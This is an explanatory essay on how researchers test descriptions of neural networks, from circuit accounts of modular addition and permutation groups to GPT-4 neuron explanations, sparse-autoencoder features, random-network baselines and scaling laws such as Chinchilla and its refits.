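*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one method, which it calls an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem gives conditions under which a number can be identified from its remainders after several divisions. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer down to a few near ties, such as 17 and 25 above, and the frequencies together leave only one. This is a reasonable description of what the Clock and the Pizza have in common, but it is too coarse to predict which sums will fail when someone removes a circle. To predict that, we still need to know which of the two the network is.

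### Two accounts of how networks combine permutations

A list of five items has 120 permutations, or reorderings. To combine two permutations, we can use the left one to pick entries from the right one. If the left list is 3 1 4 5 2 and the right list is 4 2 5 1 3, we take the third entry of the right list, then the first, and so on, which gives 5 4 1 3 2. Permutations with this rule form a group, which is a set with a suitable rule for combining its members. The numbers used in modular addition also form a group, so a good explanation of a network trained on one of these rules might extend to a network trained on the other.

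Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed such an explanation. A representation of a group turns each member a into a matrix ρ(a), a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined member. They claimed that the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each answer c by

score(c) = trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)

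where c⁻¹ undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The trace is largest when c = ab. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n), where n is the number at which the count restarts. This is Nanda's formula again, for one frequency.

For permutations of five items, Chughtai and colleagues' main network used two representations. The "sign" representation is a single number, +1 if the permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Together they accounted for 85% of the variation in the scores. When the researchers removed the part of the units' activity that matched ρ(ab) in the standard representation, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, where guessing would give 4.79. When they removed the parts that matched ρ(a) and ρ(b) alone,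 the loss didn't change. They also trained 50 networks from different random starts, which used different sets of representations, so a full description of one network may not fit another.

Their tests were much like Nanda's, but within the year Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) disputed the result in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They repeated the experiment and found no need for matrix multiplication. They looked at the numbers each unit receives before it replaces negative values with zero. In almost every unit, these took only a few distinct values, which depended on simple facts about the two lists.

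In one of their examples, the unit uses only j, the first entry of the left list, and k, the position of the number 5 in the right list. The left list contributes 6 − 2j and the right list contributes 2k − 6, for a total of 2(k − j). The combined list starts with the entry in position j of the right list, so the total is 0 exactly when the combined list starts with 5. In the two lists above, j and k are both 3, so the total is 0. If the right list were 4 5 2 1 3 instead, k would be 2, the total would be −2, and the combined list would start with 2.

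The unit replaces −2 with 0, so its output is the same as for a true zero. A second unit with the signs reversed distinguishes the two cases, because the two together give 2|k − j|, which is zero only if 5 comes first. The network has similar detectors for other numbers and places, and 25 of them, one for each number in each place, are enough to identify any combined list. All the permutations that put a given number in a given place form what mathematicians call a coset, hence the paper's title.

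These two accounts fit the same network because they overlap mathematically. Any quantity that averages zero and depends only on which number is in one given place belongs entirely to the standard representation. A coset unit would therefore pass Chughtai's test for that representation whether or not it multiplies matrices. We can also calculate how a coset unit's output should vary with a, b and the product ab by counting the 25 equally likely combinations of j and k. Here are the results next to the shares that Chughtai and colleagues measured, with the same calculation for the units that track even and odd permutations.

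| Units | Depends on a alone | Depends on b alone | Depends on ab alone | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, measured | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| Standard, from the coset unit | 38.8% | 38.8% | 11.8% | 10.6% |
| Sign, measured | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Sign, from the coset unit | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |

Chughtai and colleagues suggested that the remainder was a side effect of multiplying with such simple units. The coset account gives the remainder's approximate size without any adjustable parameters. But many units that add two numbers and set negative results to zero would have shares near 40% for a and b, so the agreement doesn't prove that these units work as the coset account describes.

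Chughtai's removal experiment doesn't distinguish between the two accounts either. A pair of opposite coset units outputs 0 when the combined list starts with 5, and averages 4 otherwise. That difference is the only part of the pair's output that depends on the product alone, and removing it would ruin the network's performance under either account. The experiment therefore confirmed where the network holds information about the answer, but not how it computes the answer.

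Stander and colleagues tested their proposed circuit's properties with their own interventions and report that the results confirmed it. They also took the disagreement as a warning that it is extremely hard to be confident about an interpretation, even in a setting this simple. Researchers still use the network and the task to test ideas. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), for example, trains on 40% of the 14,400 pairs of permutations and adds related tasks such as computing aba⁻¹.

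In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) combined parts of both accounts. In the standard representation, one can picture the five items as points in four-dimensional space, all equally far apart. Each matrix moves these points onto one another. A unit that tracks the points therefore takes only a few distinct values, as Stander found, and stays within the representation that Chughtai found.

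They then used the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for particular networks. Running all 14,400 pairs would establish a network's accuracy, but a correct explanation should allow a faster proof by identifying features of the weights that guarantee right answers for many pairs at once. Their proof took about a third as long as checking every pair, and for a little under half of the networks it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. They could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. This is a demanding test because any gap in the explanation weakens the guarantee. But the proof only concerns accuracy, so it doesn't rule out a different explanation that gives an equally good guarantee.

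### Simplified models and new inputs

Researchers can compare a description with the network on every possible input when there are only 12,769 sums or 14,400 pairs. Most tasks have far too many inputs for that, so a description that fits every input tested may fail on others.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained transformers on tasks with known rules, including matching opening and closing brackets, and then simplified the trained networks with standard interpretability tools. One tool keeps only the few directions in which the internal activity varies most, and another sorts the activity into a small number of clusters. They then ran the simplified networks and compared their answers with those of the originals.

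The simplified versions matched the originals closely on inputs like the training data, but less closely on new kinds of input, such as brackets nested more deeply than in training. Sometimes the original network handled the new inputs correctly and the simplified version failed, and sometimes the simplified version followed the rule better. The second kind of mismatch is easier to miss, because a researcher who knows the rule may take the simplified version's correct answers as evidence that it describes the network correctly. Someone relying on it would then expect the network to succeed where it fails.

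The method of simplification partly explains the problem. It discards directions in which the activity hardly varies on familiar inputs, but these may matter a great deal on unfamiliar ones. Even on familiar inputs, the share of variation is a poor measure of importance. In Chughtai's standard units, about 77% of the variation depended on a or b alone and did not affect the answers, while the 11% that depended on the product was essential.

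### Several algorithms for one network

Interventions and new inputs can rule out many descriptions, but more than one may remain. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. They then applied the criteria that researchers normally use to accept an explanation.

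They tried two strategies. In the first, they looked for a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, then interpreted it. They found several such parts, and a single part could have several valid interpretations. In the second, they started with a possible algorithm and looked for internal activity that matched its steps, including under interventions. Several algorithms matched, and a single algorithm could match the network in more than one place.

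Suppose a network has to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One hidden unit turns on if at least one input is 1, and a second turns on if both are. The output is the first unit minus the second, with negative values replaced by zero. We could describe this last step as "the first unit is on and the second is off" or as "the two units differ". These descriptions agree on all four possible inputs because the second unit is never on without the first.

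In this case, we can test the two descriptions with an intervention. If we force the second unit on and the first off, the network computes 0 − 1 and outputs 0, so the first description is right and the second is wrong. Méloux and colleagues found that interventions sometimes left more than one candidate. They suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets us predict and control the network, and that anyone who requires uniqueness will need stricter criteria.

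## Testing short descriptions of large language models

Nobody knows what rule a large language model follows when it predicts text, so researchers cannot compare a description of the model with a rule they chose, as they can for modular addition. They can still test the description on new text, check whether an untrained network yields descriptions that look just as good, and alter the model to see what changes. They have run these tests on two kinds of short description. One is a sentence about what makes a single part of the model active. The other is a scaling law, a formula for how a model's errors fall as it grows and trains on more text.

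### Descriptions of single neurons

A neuron is one of the network's units, and it fires on a token when its output there is above zero. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives excerpts of text on which the neuron fires strongly, marked with how strongly it fires on each token, and writes a short description such as "years between 2000 and 2003".
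2. GPT-4 then receives only the description and some text, and guesses how strongly the neuron fires on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the neuron's real activity, with 1 for a perfect match.

About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, scored 0.8 or more. Bills and colleagues took a score that high to mean that the description accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activity.

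*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) showed how a wrong description can get a perfect score. The method scores each neuron's description on ten excerpts, five on which the neuron fires most strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5%, so the error almost never affects the score.

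They therefore wrote sentences to test the descriptions of 300 of the 1,700 best-scoring neurons. The neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the phrases they fired on fitted the description. A neuron described as responding to "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. F1, the standard way to combine the two percentages, was 0.56, where 1 is perfect. Descriptions paired with neurons at random scored 0, so GPT-4's descriptions do contain information. But the original score didn't predict which descriptions were accurate. Its correlation with F1 was −0.1, although all 300 neurons had original scores between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow would hide a moderate relationship.

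Huang and colleagues also tried combining several neurons with similar descriptions, using a linear probe to weight them.

| Neurons combined | F1, neurons chosen by description | F1, neurons chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Each added neuron brings another fitted constant, and with sixteen neurons, almost any choice of them fits well. The steady improvement in the middle column's scores therefore does not by itself show progress.

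### Altering the neurons

A neuron can fire on years without affecting what the model does with them. To test for an effect, Huang and colleagues copied a neuron's activity from one prompt into another. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the value it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

They applied this test to tasks such as converting units, comparing numbers, choosing a verb's tense and naming capitals. For each task, they ranked a layer's neurons by how strongly GPT-4's descriptions linked them to the relevant concept, then replaced the activity of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. On most tasks, this changed the answer about as often as replacing random neurons did. The only exception was numbers, where the descriptions did better than chance.

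Huang and colleagues agree that a network spreads a concept over many neurons, possibly hundreds, and they found no task on which altering just one was enough. But the descriptions also did not help to find effective groups of neurons. When they instead ranked neurons by how closely their firing followed the relevant words, groups of the same size had much larger effects. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in this ranking produced 80% of the effect of replacing the whole layer.

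In fairness, GPT-4 received information only about what made each neuron fire, not about the neuron's effects. The cyclist with the heart-rate formula likewise had only a log of ordinary rides.

The descriptions were also vague. More than 30% of them contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether a neuron described as "mentions of pizza and related food items" should fire on spaghetti. Huang and colleagues suggested using a formal language instead, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) does this with a structured language for describing what activates part of a model.

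### Features and sparse networks

Researchers now often describe features instead of neurons. They find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activity of one layer from a much longer list of numbers, most of which must be zero at any moment. Each number in the list is a feature. Researchers hope that each feature responds to only one thing, since a neuron may respond to several.

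The scoring has also changed. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses a version in which a language model writes the description from some examples, then predicts which sequences in a separate set, not used to write the description, will activate the feature. The choice of text still matters a great deal. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported much lower scores on randomly chosen text than on a mixture of random text and the text that activates a feature most, although its features still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers.

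*Sparse Transformer* (2026) trains the language model itself so that only a few of its neurons fire at a time, instead of using a second network. GPT-4o-mini described 100 neurons from each model and then judged, for 20 new examples per neuron, whether the neuron fired.

| Model | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Ordinary model, small | 56.5% |
| Ordinary model with the same prediction error as the sparse one | 60.5% |
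| Ordinary model with as many neurons as the sparse one | 66.7% |
| Sparse model | 86.6% |

The comparison with an equally wide model is the most useful because it shows that the gain comes from sparsity, not from having more neurons. However, the neuron fired on half of the 20 examples, whereas in ordinary text most neurons of this kind almost never fire. Suppose a neuron fires on 1% of excerpts and the judge is right 86.6% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. In 10,000 excerpts, the judge would correctly pick out 87 of the 100 on which the neuron fires and wrongly pick out about 1,330 others, so only 6% of its positive predictions would be right. A description with this score is good for telling two situations apart, but much less useful for finding a neuron's activity in a large body of text.

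The newer methods also test how a feature affects the model's output. In the test that *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses, researchers increase, reverse or remove a feature's activity, and a language model judges whether the described concept becomes more or less common in the output. A survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), ranks such tests as the most rigorous. They are also hard to pass cleanly; *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can do this research by themselves, points out that the change has to affect the intended meaning without making the model produce broken text or ignore its instructions. The 86.6% above comes from predicting activity, so it is not evidence that the sparse model's descriptions would pass these tests.

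### Features of networks that have learned nothing

If a description's score reflects something the model has learned, it should be lower for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals, which left the networks unable to predict text. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of these networks, used a language model to describe 100 features from each layer they examined, and scored the descriptions in the usual way.

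For the largest model, the random networks' scores overlapped with those of the trained one. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced the trained model's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token entering the network) with fresh random numbers every time, and the scores fell almost to chance.

Part of the explanation is that a random network scrambles the same word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can easily find a feature that responds to that word. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the random networks it was usually one or a few, at every layer. In the trained model the number grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers respond to more abstract properties of the text.

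The descriptions of the random features may well be correct. A feature that fires on the word "most" does so in new text as well as old. But the high score doesn't show that training produced the feature or that the model uses it for anything.

However, earlier studies that Heap and colleagues cite found clear differences between trained and random networks, one in single-layer transformers and another in transformers trained on chess games. Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in their smallest models. They claim only that the average score can't show whether sparse autoencoders find anything of interest in trained models. Two models can have the same average even if one has thousands of abstract features and the other has none.

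### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose signal matched the photographs, because it tested a huge number of spots without correcting for chance matches.

Méloux and colleagues take this as a model for their own field in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). They propose that researchers run every analysis on randomised copies of a network as well as on the real one, much as astronomers compared the Solar System with random ones. With B randomised copies,

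p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

If p is small, chance is a poor explanation for the score. Twenty copies are enough for p to fall below 0.05, since the lowest possible p is then 1/21, or about 0.048. The researchers used 100 copies to test three things that linear probes can detect in language models.

| What the probe reads | Model | Better than the randomised copies? |
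|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | in no layer |
| Parts of speech | BERT | only in the middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia, 160 million parameters | yes, clearly so in the last layers |

The first result is the most striking because the probes beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer. But the words of a review reveal a lot about whether it is positive, and a random network passes on much of that information. The probe's success is therefore no evidence for anything beyond what was already in the words, though the paper warns that this does not prove the trained network has no information about the matter.

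The third result depends on the chance model, in which the copies kept the trained embeddings and only the layers after them were random. The probe's R² was about 0.45 on the embeddings alone and 0.38 after the random layers. It was slightly higher after the trained layers than after the random ones. Most of the geography that the probe could read from the model was therefore already in the trained embeddings. Someone comparing the model with fully random networks would have attributed all of it to the layers.

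According to the paper, a researcher who thinks that a network follows one definite algorithm, and that finding it takes better methods rather than statistics, still needs evidence that singles out that algorithm. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a tiny network. Two units, A and B, each copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The network still works with B removed, so A seems to explain the behaviour, but it also works with A removed. A comparison with random networks can't settle which explanation is right. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 does help, because the output becomes 1, which an explanation with only B would not predict. Doing the same to B shows that the correct explanation needs both units. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which units to force.

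A formula can support three claims. One-sentence descriptions do best on the first, as summaries of what activates part of a model, and researchers can measure their error rates. The better descriptions also hold for new text, which is the second claim. Very little of this evidence supports the third, that the description identifies a part of the mechanism. Most direct tests of GPT-4's descriptions of single neurons gave evidence against that claim.

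### Scaling laws

A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. The most widely used scaling law gives the loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The other five letters are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable.

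Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) introduced this form in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with up to about 16 billion parameters, and obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They used their results to plan a model called Chinchilla, which would take about as much computation as an existing one, Gopher, but have a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times the data. The formula gives these losses:

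| Model | Parameters | Tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Gopher's main problem was a shortage of data, and making it larger could have lowered its loss by at most 0.05. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. This tested the scaling law on a new case, well outside the range of the models used to fit it. It was also an intervention, since they chose N and D themselves. A scaling law resembles Kepler's third law in this respect.

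### Opposite advice from similar curves

Two years earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had also found that loss falls as a power law, but they gave quite different advice on how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget, a larger model has to be trained on less data. In Hoffmann's formula, the loss for a given C is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The best N then grows as C^(β/(α+β)), which is the square root of C if the two exponents are equal. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the best N does grow roughly as the square root of C, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had found that it grows as C^0.73.

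| With 100 times the computation | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 29 times as many | 3.5 times as many |
| Hoffmann | 10 times as many | 10 times as many |

Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the difference between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results to how Kaplan's team had counted the computation in the last layer, and to training settings that did not suit the smaller models. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning-rate schedule, which controls how quickly the training steps shrink, because Kaplan's team had not adjusted it to the length of each run. The schedule turned out not to be the main cause. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced the discrepancy with two-layer transformers by changing whether N includes the embeddings.

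Whether the parameter count N includes embeddings changes the exponent. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a two-layer model of width 512 has 6 million parameters in its layers and 26 million in its embeddings. A model the size of GPT-3 has 174 billion in its layers and only 0.6 billion in its embeddings. From the smaller model to the larger one, N grows by a factor of 28,000 without the embeddings and 5,500 with them. Kaplan and colleagues left them out, which made the best model size appear to grow faster than it does. The formula doesn't show this choice, although it was reasonable and they explained it openly.

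Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered about 240 of Hoffmann's data points from a published figure, fitted the same formula again, and found a separate problem with Hoffmann's constants.

| | Hoffmann's constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Growth of the best N with 100 times the computation | 8 times | 10.6 times |
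| Predicted advantage of Chinchilla over Gopher | 0.057 | 0.026 |

The published constants fitted the recovered points badly. They also imply that data should grow faster than model size, which contradicts Hoffmann's own advice. Two other methods in the same paper gave about the same growth rate for both, and the refitted constants agree with those methods. Besiroglu and colleagues also noted that margins of error as narrow as those published would have required more than 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500.

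The correction changed the individual constants but not the advice or the prediction that Chinchilla would beat Gopher. The two versions' predicted losses differ by only 0.04 for Chinchilla itself, but by 0.13 for unlimited parameters and data, which is more than twice the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. Anyone who used E, the predicted loss in that unlimited case, to estimate how good a language model can ever become would have been relying on the least certain part of the formula.

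Leaving E out is worse. Suppose the true loss is 2 + 100/√D, and someone measures it at 10,000 tokens (3.0) and at a million (2.1). A power law without a constant passes exactly through both points, but its exponent is 0.08 instead of 0.5. At 100 million tokens it predicts a loss of 1.47, when the true value is 2.01 and no amount of data could bring it below 2. Barkeshli and colleagues report that in practice this omission can make a fitted exponent less than half its true value.

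They also argue against Hoffmann's formula itself, because it has little theoretical support and often fits worse than separate curves for N and D. They recommend finding the best split of a budget by fitting a small neural network to the measured losses instead, which was more accurate in their tests. This may be good advice for planning a training run within the measured range, but it replaces a short description of neural networks with another neural network that would itself need describing.

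### Formulas found by AI systems

AI systems have begun to search for scaling laws. In *SLDBench v2*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight systems 30 sets of past training results and asked for a formula that would predict larger runs. The systems could use any variables and any form of equation. The larger runs stayed hidden until the end, so a formula earned no credit just for fitting the visible data well.

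When the systems received all the smaller runs at once, their median R² on the hidden runs was between 0.72 and 0.75, compared with 0.455 for a standard power law. However, Meng and colleagues had kept only the tasks on which that power law scored 0.8 or less, which excluded half of the 60 suitable tasks they started from. The benchmark shows that the systems can improve on the usual formula where it works poorly, but it was not designed to measure how often that happens.

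In a second version, the systems were charged the cost of the original training run for each result they requested, and had to choose when to stop requesting more. The median R² fell to between 0.24 and 0.57, depending on the system.

| System | R² with all results | R² when buying results | Median share of the total cost spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.751 | 0.570 | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.728 | 0.514 | 35% |
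| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.753 | 0.255 | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.723 | 0.235 | 18% |

The systems did worse when they had to ask for data because they bought mostly cheap, small runs. In the 67 trials where a system bought everything, it did about as well as with all the results provided, so having to ask was not itself the difficulty. In one task, the natural formula has three constants for each type of network, which two runs per type cannot determine. Formulas that agree on small runs can also differ widely on large ones, a difficulty astronomers also had with galaxies.

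When the systems bought their own data, 32% of the runs produced either no usable formula or one that did no better than predicting the average of the hidden results. With all the data, 11% did. Spending more did not guarantee success, since Claude Opus 5.5 did best while spending among the least. Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fitted a fixed formula to runs chosen by simple rules. Sampling the whole range of prices for each type of network worked better than buying the cheapest runs of every type.

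### Deriving the exponents

The evidence supports using scaling laws to summarize the fitted models and to predict new ones that are not too different from them. It does not establish whether the laws follow from how networks learn. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws, which were discovered before they were explained. They say that nobody yet knows why the loss follows a power law or what sets its exponent, but they expect a simple explanation to exist.

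The most specific attempt so far concerns the data exponent. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the fact that distant words are less closely related than neighbouring ones. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The correlation between two tokens n places apart falls as 1/n^κ.
2. In D tokens of training data, random noise hides any correlation weaker than about 1/√D.
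3. The model can therefore learn to use only the tokens within a certain distance, which grows as D^(1/(2κ)).
4. A reader who knows the last n tokens is still uncertain about the next one, and the part of this uncertainty that more context would remove falls as 1/n^γ.
5. Putting the distance from step 3 into step 4, the loss above its minimum falls as 1/D^(γ/(2κ)).

The measured value of γ is 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and 0.265 for a set of Wikipedia articles. If κ were 1, for example, the exponent for TinyStories would be 0.16, and ten times as much text would remove about 31% of the avoidable loss. The exponents calculated from the measured γ and κ are reported to closely match the training results of two types of transformer on both collections.

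This is much closer to Bohr's calculation of Rydberg's constant than to the many derivations of the Titius–Bode rule, because it yields a number without fitting it to the curve in question. But it is less independent than Bohr's calculation, which used charges and masses that did not come from hydrogen's spectrum. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained transformers at different context lengths, because there is far too little text to measure it by counting. Still, three types of transformer gave consistent values of γ, and the learning curves for different context lengths approximately fall on a single curve after rescaling, as the theory also predicts.

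The argument also assumes that a model quickly learns whatever lies within its reach, so that only distance limits what it learns. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks. The argument covers only the case where data is scarce, and it does not explain the exponent for model size.

Other causes can also produce a power law. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random walks, in which each step goes from one point of a network of 8,000 points to a randomly chosen neighbour. These data contain no power laws, and only the current point matters for predicting the next. The loss still fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75. They also trained such transformers on artificial text in which each word depended only on the one before it, and found a data exponent of about 0.5, close to the value for real text with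 the same small transformers. A growing reach cannot explain either result, because looking further back than the current point or word does not improve the prediction. Cagnetta's account may still be right for larger models and real language, but the power law by itself is weak evidence for it. The stronger test is whether the exponent changes as predicted when γ and κ change.
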